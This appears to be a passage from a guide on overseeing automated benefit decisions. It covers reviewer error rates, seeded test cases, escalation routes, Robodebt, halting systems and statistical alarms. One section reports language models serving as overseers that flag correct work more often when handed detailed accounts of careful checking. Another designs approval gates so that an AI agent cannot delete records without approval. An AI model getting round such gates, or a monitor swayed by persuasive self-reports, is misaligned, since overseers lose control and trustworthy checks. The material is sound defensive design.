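*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for keeping the two measures apart because different kinds of AI support can lead people to use different thresholds. An instruction from a manager can have the same effect. Suppose the manager tells reviewers to reject more and gives them no new training or information. Their criterion falls, but they are no better at telling right from wrong. In a week with 60 wrong and 340 correct refusals and terminations, this is what changes:

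| | Catch rate | Wrong-overturn rate | d′ | c | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 | 36 | 7 |
| Told to reject more | 80% | 7.1% | 2.31 | 0.31 | 48 | 24 |
| Better at spotting errors | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 | 48 | 7 |

If the manager sees only the catch rate, the second and third rows look the same.

The instruction may still be right, because the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. With the earlier invented losses of £2,000 for a wrong refusal and £200 for a wrong overturn, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a best criterion of about −0.25 for this batch. Reviewers would then catch 92% of the errors and overturn 18% of the correct decisions, so they currently demand far too much evidence before overturning a decision. For small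 adjustments, the same instruction would do harm. Among 1,000 adjustments with 10 errors, moving from the first row to the second would catch two more errors but overturn 51 more correct decisions.

A reviewer who catches five errors out of five on a small test has a catch rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the catches and one to the total, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Calculating d′ also assumes bell curves, and the result is less trustworthy when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

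### Correcting an audit for reviewer error

Once the agency knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct its audit results. If a share p of decisions is wrong, reviewers flag 60% of those and 2% of the rest:

flagged rate = 0.60p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.58p

Rearranging gives the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − 0.02) / 0.58

If reviewers flag 10% of the cases in an audit, the estimated share of wrong decisions is about 13.8%. If they flag 2%, the estimate is zero, because they would flag that many even if every decision were correct. With these reviewers, an auditor can't tell a small number of errors from none.

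Dividing by 0.58 also magnifies chance variation. In an audit of 300 cases with 10% flagged, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 8% to 20%, even if the 60% and the 2% are exact.

The agency's estimates of reviewers' error rates won't be exact. Suppose the 2% estimate came from a test in which reviewers overturned four of 200 decisions known to be correct. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If it is 1%, an audit that flags 2% of cases implies that 1.7% of decisions are wrong, instead of none. That is about 136 of the 8,000 weekly adjustments.

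The earlier audit found 3 errors in 300 adjustments, or 1%. With ordinary reviewers, the formula would give an impossible error rate of −1.7%, so the agency needs a more careful panel for such audits. If the panel catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags only 0.2% of correct decisions, the estimated error rate is 0.84%, or about 68 wrong adjustments a week instead of 80. The accuracy of low-tier audits depends mostly on keeping wrong flags rare, so the panel should recheck every error it finds against the original documents.

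### Why people miss rare errors

The correction assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however common errors are, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

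Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which trained radiologists and American airport screeners showed it too.

The effect seems to get much worse for extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection depended on how rare each kind of item was. At the agency, 15% of proposed refusals may be wrong while any one cause, such as a stranger's tax record,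 appears in one file in a thousand.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too fast, so many misses disappear if they can correct themselves. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that allowing corrections didn't help in harder searches. Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, points out that when targets are rare, people usually raise fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer targets, which suggests that they need stronger evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60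 people. These explanations could all be partly right.

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues list forced delays, splitting the image in two, and live eye-tracker feedback on which areas a person hasn't looked at. Video recording improved detection overall, but the gap in detection between rare and common targets remained. Results for having two people search are mixed.

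The participants in these experiments were not reviewing benefit claims. The effect may be smaller for a reviewer with 30 minutes and a fixed list of things to check, who has less opportunity to stop early than someone scanning an image for a few seconds. The experiments still give the agency good reason to measure separately how often its reviewers catch rare errors. They also support routing, which gives reviewers files where errors are more common.

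### Seeded cases and threat image projection

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the agency places among real ones. Airports have used seeded cases for years through threat image projection (TIP), in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback. Under EU rules, many airports give further training to screeners whose hit rate is too low, and these screeners can't return to screening until they pass a test.

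Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched images for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the images contained a T. Detection rose when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that contained a T and gave feedback on each. In a later experiment with eye tracking, the hit rate on the real images rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

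However, the benefit didn't extend to other kinds of target. When people had to look for both T and O but every seeded image contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that seeding drew their gaze towards shapes resembling the seeded letter. If the agency seeded only misread payslips, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but not a stranger's tax record. The agency should seed every kind of error it knows about, including ones that have happened only once or twice.

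It is less clear whether seeding improves sensitivity or mainly makes people readier to reject. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but false alarms were so rare in their experiments that a small rise would have been hard to detect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

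Chen and Howe compared two uses of the same reviewing time: adding a second reader and adding seeded images. In the first, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the second, one person read each image and spent the time saved on seeded images, which raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. A reviewer then checked what that person had marked. With simulated tumours, seeding increased both detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity and advised against a clinical trial. The participants were young adults without medical training, but the result is a reason not to replace a second reviewer with seeded cases.

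For the agency, 20 seeded refusals a week at 30 minutes each would take ten hours. Seeding another 15 wrong decisions among the 300 audited adjustments would take two and a half hours and raise the share of wrong decisions in that audit from 1% to nearly 6%. Fifteen reviewers have time for both. Somebody also has to build the cases, and staff must make sure that no seeded refusal produces a letter, a payment or a phone call to a real employer. The EDPS checklist recommends injecting anomalies only where this doesn't impair operators' performance or affect individuals, and recording both accuracy and speed.

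Twenty seeded refusals a week are enough to measure the team but not each person. After five weeks the team has judged 100, and if it caught 60, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. One reviewer would need about 15 weeks to see 20. If they caught 12, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, a range too wide to justify disciplining anyone. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of images.

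Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed screeners a sample of 600 TIP images from one European airport, and the screeners judged 34% of them to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of TIP images, and some of those may have been easy only because they looked fake.

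Invented claims would probably share flaws, such as round numbers or a claimant with no history. Past errors that the panel has confirmed make better test cases, once staff have changed the names and dates. The agency should also include unusual files in which the software was right, or reviewers will learn to treat anything odd as a test and reject it. Reviewers should know that some cases are seeded, but not which ones.

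### Loss of skill

Reviewers who always work with the software may become worse at deciding without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling (losing an ability), never-skilling (failing to develop it because AI did the work), and mis-skilling (learning the system's mistakes). Never-skilling may matter most at an agency that hires reviewers who have never decided a claim without software.

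The best-known evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which experienced doctors' unassisted detection rate fell by six percentage points after AI arrived. In reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors may instead have done worse because they were busier, as the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which can strongly affect what they find.

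A more recent Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
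| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This is better evidence than the Polish comparison because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Most doctors used the AI for only about 100 examinations, while reviewers at an agency may work with the same software for years.

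Training with AI might help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but the study covered only six doctors.

Since the evidence is mixed, the agency should measure the effect in its own staff. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system, and rotating them between tasks. The agency can build the testing into its weekly audit of 160 reductions by having reviewers calculate some of the awards from the original documents before they see the software's result. If their accuracy on these claims falls over several months while the claims stay equally hard, they are losing skill. New reviewers should spend their first few weeks calculating awards this way.

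### Testing AI models as reviewers

The same measures apply when an AI model does the first review, and its criterion can shift too. *Beyond accuracy* by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), which is not the public-services paper of the same name, tested five language models as overseers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct, and half broke one requirement. The models could always see the evidence of the error. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking.

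Overseers raised more false alarms when they were given a detailed account of careful checking, wrongly flagging 60% of correct recommendations, compared with 39% when there was no account. They caught at least 99% of the errors on average at every level of detail. Sensitivity, their ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, barely changed (2.42 and 2.66), but the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning they became readier to flag an error. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

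Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less than the three open-weight models, though they still rejected 22% to 37% of the correct recommendations when the evidence had no labels. All five are older than today's leading models. One open-weight model was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so a confidence threshold wouldn't have caught its mistakes.

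An AI reviewer with a 39% false alarm rate would be useless for small adjustments. If 10 of 1,000 adjustments were wrong, it would send people about 386 correct decisions. The agency should therefore test an AI reviewer on many claims known to be correct, as well as on known errors. The test should also include hard-to-find errors, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not test.

Testing an AI reviewer is much cheaper than testing people. The agency can test it on thousands of old claims overnight, running each one several times to see whether the answer changes. In the restaurant experiment, one model gave different answers across three identical runs in about 17% of the conditions. The agency should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model or the agency changes the instructions or the layout of the case file. As with confidence thresholds, it should set aside some claims that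 it uses only for a final test.

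## Escalating a case or a concern

A reviewer who can't settle a claim needs an answer about one person, usually within a day. A reviewer who suspects that the system is repeating a mistake needs somebody to look at claims that no reviewer has opened, and perhaps to change the software. If an agency has only one route for both, a senior officer tends to correct the claim that arrived and leave the cause alone. The invented benefits agency therefore keeps two:

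| | A hard case | A suspected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Reviewer unsure, reviewers disagree, rule unclear, possible loss above $5,000 | Three similar errors in a week, several complaints about the same point, a tribunal ruling against the method |
| Recipient | Senior claims officer, or the policy officer if the rule is unclear | Head of the system and head of appeals, jointly |
| What the reviewer sends | The case file, the disputed question and the result under each answer | The claim numbers, what they have in common and where else it might occur |
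| Time limit | One working day, then one more for a named deputy | Reply the same day, decision within two working days |
| Meanwhile | The agency holds the decision | The agency holds every decision that depends on the suspect data or rule |

An escalated case or concern should go to a named person with the power to change the outcome. *LAAF* found that writing on AI accountability often invokes human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. According to the EDPS, the external advisory group at England's exams regulator, Ofqual, lacked the authority to alter how Ofqual applied its grading algorithm. In 2020 that algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

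Concerns about a pattern across cases go to both the head of the system and the head of appeals, because the head of the system may have promised savings or a launch date and so be reluctant to order a hold. Either of them can order one, but both must agree to lift it.

### A claim the rules don't settle

Suppose a claimant, Josef Brandt, earns $1,100 a month, and the income limit is $1,800. In March he also receives $1,500 in holiday pay from a job he has left. The software counts all of it in March, for a total of $2,600, and proposes a refusal. The reviewer notices that he earned the holiday pay over six months. Spread over that period, it adds $250 a month and he qualifies, but the policy doesn't cover holiday pay.

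The reviewer sends the policy officer the file and one question: "Does holiday pay count in the month it arrives or over the months in which the person earned it?" The reviewer also notes that one answer leads to refusal and the other to payment. The policy officer can answer this in a few minutes, whereas "please advise" would require them to reread the whole claim.

The policy officer is ill, so on Wednesday the case passes automatically to a deputy, who is in court. By Thursday nobody has answered, and the agency has to act before Friday's payment run.

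### When nobody answers in time

The agency can let the software's decision stand, block it, or pay provisionally and recover the money if the refusal turns out to be right. For a new claim like Brandt's, blocking the refusal keeps the claim open and spares him an appeal, but he still gets no money. For someone already on benefits, blocking a termination keeps the payments going.

The choice depends on how much harm the delay does compared with the harm of a mistaken payment. Suppose that each week without income costs an entitled claimant $500 in debt, fees and hardship. Each week of provisional payment to someone who isn't entitled costs $200, because the agency gets only part of the money back. If p is the chance that the claimant is entitled, provisional payment does less harm when

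500p > 200(1 − p)

which is when p is above about 29%. If the reviewer thinks Brandt's chances are even, withholding the money has an expected cost of $250 a week and paying it costs $100, so the agency should pay. If only 15% of proposed refusals are wrong, the same figures argue against provisional payment for every refusal in the queue ($170 against $75).

Other decisions call for other defaults:

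| Decision awaiting an answer | Harm from waiting | Harm from a mistake | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment of a few dollars | Small | Small, and the next payment can correct it | Let it stand |
| $8,000 back payment to a bank account changed yesterday | A few days' delay | The money may be gone for good | Block it |
| Termination of a benefit | A few more payments | Loss of the only income | Block it and keep paying |
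| Refusal of a new claim that a reviewer doubts | No income in the meantime | An overpayment, partly recoverable | Pay provisionally |

A claimant who accepts provisional payment may end up owing money. The agency should explain this before paying and let the claimant decline. It also needs legal authority to pay before it has decided the claim.

The default also affects how quickly managers answer. If silence confirms a refusal, a manager with a backlog can clear it by doing nothing. A default that costs the agency money gives managers a reason to reply. The agency should count how often deadlines pass without a reply, because a default that applies every week is in effect its policy.

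In Brandt's case, the deputy does not reply, so a provisional payment goes out on Friday. The policy officer returns on Monday and decides that holiday pay counts over the months in which the person earned it. This decision goes into the reviewers' written criteria with its date, and somebody searches for earlier refusals that involved holiday pay.

### Two reviewers and a tie-breaker

Under the four-eyes principle, at least two people check a high-stakes decision before it takes effect. They can work in parallel, as in blind double review, or in sequence, where the second person sees the first one's answer.

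Parallel and sequential review can perform very differently with the same staff. In the earlier week with 60 wrong refusals and terminations, one reviewer who catches 60% of wrong decisions finds 36. If two such reviewers work in parallel and make independent mistakes, at least one of them objects to 84% of the errors, or about 50. If they work in sequence, and the second accepts half of the first one's approvals unread but judges the rest independently, the pair catches 72%, or about 43. If the second always follows the first, the agency doubles its review hours and still catches 36.

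Reviewers can work in separate rooms and still not be independent. Two reviewers who read the same faulty summary will probably miss the same error, and a junior reviewer may not want to contradict a manager. The second reviewer needs the original documents and shouldn't report to the first. Sequential review still suits checks with a definite answer, such as whether the account number on a payment matches the one on the claimant's form, because the second person can verify the answer in seconds.

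In the parallel example, the two reviewers would disagree on about 42 of the 400 decisions. The software would be wrong in about 29 of those, or 68%, because reviewers are much more likely to disagree about a wrong decision than a correct one. That is well above the 29% threshold, so a disagreement over a new claim justifies provisional payment until somebody breaks the tie. Only 1% of decisions on small adjustments are wrong, so the software would be wrong in only about 11% of the disagreements over them.

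The EDPS checklist calls for a documented tie-breaker, with senior management as a further step, for disagreements between two people or between a person and a high-confidence system. It doesn't specify who should win. Suppose the software is 97% confident in a refusal, the score is calibrated, and one of the same reviewers objects. If the reviewer is as good on these files as on others, they would object to 18 of the 30 wrong refusals in every 1,000, and to about 19 of the 970 correct ones. The objection therefore raises the chance of an error from 3% to nearly half, which a rule favoring the more confident party would ignore.

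The score may also be about something other than the disputed fact, as the 99% in Ana Novak's file was. The tie-breaker should therefore start from that fact and look for evidence that settles it, for example by calling an employer, which can be more useful than a third opinion.

### When an AI agent has to ask

Operators can't rely on an AI agent to escalate by itself. The EDPS warns that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if it has no explicit mechanism for deferring to a person. The triggers for escalation should therefore be in the tools the agent uses. At the agency, the tool that deletes claimant records won't run without approval, regardless of the agent's confidence level.

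*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review. In an advisory review, a person can record a rejection, but the agent can still carry out the action. An effective gate applies the person's answer at the point where the action happens, so a rejection prevents it. The agency can test this by rejecting a harmless deletion and checking whether the record is still there.

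Suppose the agent that cleans up duplicates wants to delete 212 records. It should give the reviewer more than "Continue with clean-up?" It should list the records and state that 9 of them have a payment due on Friday, that it matched those 9 on name and address only, and that staff can restore any deleted record from backup for 30 days. The reviewer can approve all of the deletions, approve the other 203, refuse, or ask for more evidence. If nobody answers, the agent deletes nothing and can work on something else.

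The approval should cover only the listed records. If the agent adds a record during the pause, or a claimant updates one on the list, the agent has to ask again. The agent should also pause before making the first change, because stopping halfway through merging two records could leave a claimant with neither.

The agency's log records the proposed action, the evidence shown, the person's name and answer, the time, and what the agent then did. Jarmak describes giving each outside action an identifier and recording the intended action before carrying it out. If the agent crashes after sending a payment but before recording that it was sent, its replacement can retry under the same identifier, and the payment system can recognise the duplicate.

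### Five wrong matches from one employer

During one week, five reviewers at the agency each stop a refusal because the software has matched a stranger's income to the claim. Each sends the match back to an income officer, who removes it. All five claimants get the right decision, but none of the reviewers knows about the other four cases.

The pattern becomes visible only because the income officers record the employer behind every wrong match. All five records came from the same haulage company, which passes the agency's limit of three similar errors in a week. (A fixed limit is crude, since five errors from an employer with 20,000 staff may be ordinary. Statistical alarms can allow for size.)

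On Thursday afternoon an income officer sends the five claim numbers to the head of the system and the head of appeals, with a note that every record lacks a valid tax number. They reply the same day and pause all refusals and reductions that rely on the company's data. Existing payments continue, and claims that involve other employers go ahead as usual.

A search finds 120 claims matched to the company since it changed its payroll software a month earlier. The new software puts staff numbers in the tax number field, so the model has been matching on names and years of birth. Checking the 120 claims takes 20 hours at ten minutes each, and 35 of the matches are wrong. Besides the five refusals, the wrong matches led to 18 reductions and 12 small adjustments that no reviewer had seen. The agency repays those 30 people without waiting for them to complain, asks the company for corrected data,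 and adds a rule that rejects any record whose tax number has the wrong format.

Correcting only the five claims would have left six of every seven errors uncorrected. The agency also tells the five reviewers what their corrections led to, because people who never hear back may stop reporting.

### Appeals

An appeal is an escalation by the person affected. Like a reviewer's escalation, it should have a recipient who can change the decision, a deadline and a rule about what happens in the meantime. For example, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency not recover a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery.

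Appeals can reveal errors that everyone inside the agency missed, because claimants know their own circumstances. But appeals are a skewed sample of those errors. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 24 claimants each week, 12 who speak the main language and 12 who don't. If five people in the first group appeal, one in the second does, and the other 18 don't, an agency that looked only at appeals would conclude that the system fails main-language speakers five times as often, although it wrongly refused the same number in each group.

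The agency should pass every successful appeal to the pattern route to find out who else the same error affected. It still needs its random audits to find errors that produce no appeals. Carney, who was a member of the tribunal that ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) that Australian law now handles individual social security grievances well but that reform has not adequately addressed systemic harms.

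### Where the Robodebt warnings stopped

Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which a person's declared income differed from tax records. Officers checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply payment details. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt instead started with 866,857 possible overpayments and made the recipients explain them, sometimes for periods five years back. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

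If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system averaged their income over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed a correct annual total without being warned how the department would use it.

The scheme thus treated a failure to respond as grounds for a debt, and the department profited when people didn't respond. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online system.

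Many people objected to Robodebt, although the EDPS's account stresses staff who processed notices without proper review. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lets readers trace each warning to the point where it stopped. The Department of Social Services, which appears in several of these warnings, was responsible for benefits law and policy.

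| Date | Warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law, which uses fortnightly income | Human Services removed references to averaging from its proposal, which then went to Cabinet |
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Work on the proposal sped up |
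| 2015 | About 60% of the people in a pilot didn't respond | A draft brief for the head of Human Services went no further |
| 2016–17 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | Her managers, then the head of the department, who didn't engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The department's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging | The Commission found that the permanent head told staff to stop working on it |
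| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about legality | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt | Human Services didn't appeal, and kept averaging in other cases |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC drafted a critical report | The head of the department decided that it should remain unfinished |
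| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services paid the bill and never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt | It took five weeks to reach the minister |

The 95% figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it was reason enough to stop and find out. Taylor's last attempt was unusually direct. When the head of the department assured staff in January 2017 that the way it calculated debts had not changed, she wrote back "you are being misled", according to The Canberra Times.

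The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, about five years after the first legal advice, when a court case was about to expose the method. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who had died by suicide.

The tribunal ruling shows most clearly why a route for escalating hard cases can't replace one for escalating patterns. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions for the person who had appealed but continued as before with everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish such rulings, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size.

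An effective escalation route would have sent the ruling to someone with the authority to suspend averaging and a duty to reply in writing. The Commission's recommendations cover parts of this. It called for a system that brings significant tribunal decisions to department heads, a process for managers to respond to front-line staff, and standards for documenting important decisions. It also recommended giving officials who receive draft legal advice three months to have it finalised or record why it was not.

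Three months is too long to wait unless the affected decisions are put on hold. At its height Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week, or about 260,000 in three months. The escalation route would also have needed to bring the warnings together. The legal advice, the 95% figure and the missing replies were each alarming, and together they showed that the department would issue mostly inaccurate debts, on a doubtful legal basis, to people who often hadn't answered its letters.

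Better forms and deadlines might still have failed, because the Commission found that senior officials had actively concealed the problem. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a later inquiry found 97 breaches by 12 current and former public servants. The former department head's breaches included creating a culture that kept people from properly raising problems. When a warning threatens the person who receives it, staff need to be able to take it to another body that can demand documents. The Ombudsman had powers to compel answers and documents in 2017, but relied on the departments' cooperation.

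## Halting a system and restarting it

When the haulage company's faulty records came to light, the benefits agency held only the refusals and reductions that relied on them. This was a partial halt. A halt suspends a system, or one of its functions, until it meets set conditions for restart. The agency should decide in advance what it can stop, who may do so without asking, and what takes over:

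| What stops | Example | Who can stop it without permission | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Matching tax records to claims | Any income officer, for one working day | Officers match records by hand for new claims |
| One group of cases | Claims that involve one employer | Head of the system or head of appeals | Existing payments continue and reviewers check the claims |
| One model version | Last night's update to the document reader | Engineer on duty | The previous version, if it still works |
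| The whole system | All decisions and letters | Any reviewer for four hours, either head for longer | Last approved payments continue and staff decide urgent claims |

Both heads must agree before anything they have stopped can restart. A narrow halt affects fewer claimants, but it only works if staff know where the fault is. If they don't, it is safer to stop more than necessary and restart the unaffected parts one by one.

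### When switching off does harm

If somebody switches off the agency's whole system on a Thursday evening, nobody gets paid on Friday. The halt should therefore stop changes to payments but let payments continue at the last approved amount. Some people will get a few dollars too much, and others will wait for an increase. New claimants have no last approved amount, so they need a provisional payment or a quick decision from a person.

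Staff can't decide every claim while the system is halted. Even if they worked as fast as reviewers check decisions, handling all 10,000 claims would take about 1,930 hours a week, and fifteen reviewers have 375 in total. The fallback plan therefore needs an order of priority, presumably starting with claims from people without any income.

Gaube and colleagues note that people who take over from a failed system need to know enough about the situation to do so safely. The agency's staff therefore need a list of unfinished claims that they can open while the system is down.

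California's rules for driverless cars also distinguish halting a system from switching it off. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lets local officials close an emergency zone to driverless cars. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, because a car that stopped there could block a fire engine.

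### What should trigger a halt

Some errors are bad enough that a single one should stop the function that caused it. At the agency, these could include cutting off the only income of someone in hospital, or an AI agent deleting records without approval. One such event can also show that the agency has misjudged the risk. For example, if the agency were right to expect a certain disaster once in 20 years, the chance of it happening in the system's first month would be about 0.4%.

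More ordinary errors call for a statistical alarm, which compares the number of errors in the audits with the number that chance would explain.

The agency should also halt when its oversight stops working, even if it knows of no errors. Nakrani suggests disabling a high-risk type of action when there are too few reviewers for it. The agency could use these triggers:

- Staff complete fewer than 200 of the week's 300 audits of small adjustments. The agency then holds the next adjustments.
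- Logs are missing for part of a night. The agency holds that night's decisions, because it couldn't later find the people affected by an error.
- Reviewers catch six or fewer of the week's 20 seeded refusals. If their catch rate were still 60%, this would happen in less than 1% of weeks.

Unusually good results deserve a check too, because the auditors may have stopped looking properly. One week without any errors in the 300 audits may be luck, but if 1% of adjustments are wrong, there is only a 0.2% chance of two such weeks in a row.

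### A weekly control chart

A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the range within which it would normally vary by chance. With 300 audits a week and a usual error rate of 1%, the agency expects three errors a week. The standard deviation is √(300 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 1.72. The upper limit on a three-sigma chart is three standard deviations above the mean, or 8.2 errors, so nine errors in a week set off the alarm.

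If the error rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once in five years. But if the rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm in the first week is only 55%, and each further week of delay adds about 160 wrong decisions among the 8,000 adjustments. If the rate rises to 2%, the chance of an alarm is 15% each week, and the average wait is almost seven weeks.

The chart also depends on the normal rate being 1%. If it is actually 1.5%, false alarms come about twice a year. The agency should therefore pool at least a few months of audits to estimate the rate before it relies on the chart.

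### Wald's sequential test

The agency doesn't have to wait until the end of the week. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that updates a score after every case and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To decide between error rates of 1% and 3%, each case changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 3% than at 1%:

wrong decision: ln(0.03 / 0.01) = +1.099

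correct decision: ln(0.97 / 0.99) = −0.0204

The stopping points depend on the mistakes the agency will tolerate. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of halting a system with a 1% error rate, and a 10% chance of accepting one with a 3% error rate:

halt at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89

accept at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

Three errors among the first 22 cases trigger a halt, because 3 × 1.099 − 19 × 0.0204 = 2.91. Two errors alone are never enough to trigger one. If there are no errors, the agency accepts the system after 111 cases.

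By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 216 cases on average when the error rate is 1% and about 181 when it is 3%. A fixed-sample test with the same risks would need nearly 400.

This test suits a question that needs one answer, such as whether a new model version is good enough, but it is a poor way to monitor a system indefinitely. If the agency kept adding to the same score, a year of good performance would lower it to about −144. If the error rate then rose to 3%, the score would take about 37 weeks to climb back to the halting point. The agency could instead start a new test after each acceptance, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the agency would wrongly halt a good system about every 14 weeks.

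### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart uses the same steps as Wald's test but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + step)

A long run of correct decisions therefore doesn't hide a later problem. With an alarm at 6.3, false alarms are about as rare as on the three-sigma chart, which allows a fair comparison:

| True error rate | Average wait for an alarm, weekly chart | Average wait, cumulative-sum chart |
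|---|---|---|
| 1% (false alarm) | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 2% | 6.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| 3% | 1.8 weeks | 1.5 weeks |

The gain is modest for a rise to 3% and larger for a rise to 2%, because the cumulative-sum chart adds up small increases. Seven errors a week would never set off the three-sigma chart, but they add about 1.7 points a week to the cumulative-sum chart and set off its alarm by the fourth week.

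Both charts can miss a fault that affects only a small group. If the agency audits a language group separately, that group needs its own chart with its own baseline. More charts mean more false alarms, so the agency may have to raise each chart's threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

The agency can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of delay:

yearly cost = false alarms a year × cost of a false halt + real faults a year × weeks of delay × loss per week

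Suppose a false halt costs $10,000 in staff time and late adjustments. A real rise to 3% happens once every two years and causes 160 extra errors a week. This is what three thresholds would cost if each error loses a claimant $50, and if it loses them $500:

| Threshold | False alarms | Average delay | Yearly cost at $50 an error | Yearly cost at $500 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Every 46 weeks | 1.0 week | $15,400 | $51,600 |
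| 6.3 | Every 5.5 years | 1.5 weeks | $7,700 | $60,200 |
| 8.0 | Every 30 years | 1.9 weeks | $7,900 | $75,900 |

Raising the threshold by one point reduces the frequency of false alarms by a factor of about 2.7 and adds roughly a quarter of a week to the delay. If each error costs $50, it hardly matters whether the agency chooses a threshold of 6.3 or 8. If each error costs $500, the lowest of the three thresholds is best, even though it produces a false alarm almost every year.

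The frequency of real faults is usually the least certain number in this calculation, because a new system has no history. The agency can try a few guesses and see whether the best threshold changes much.

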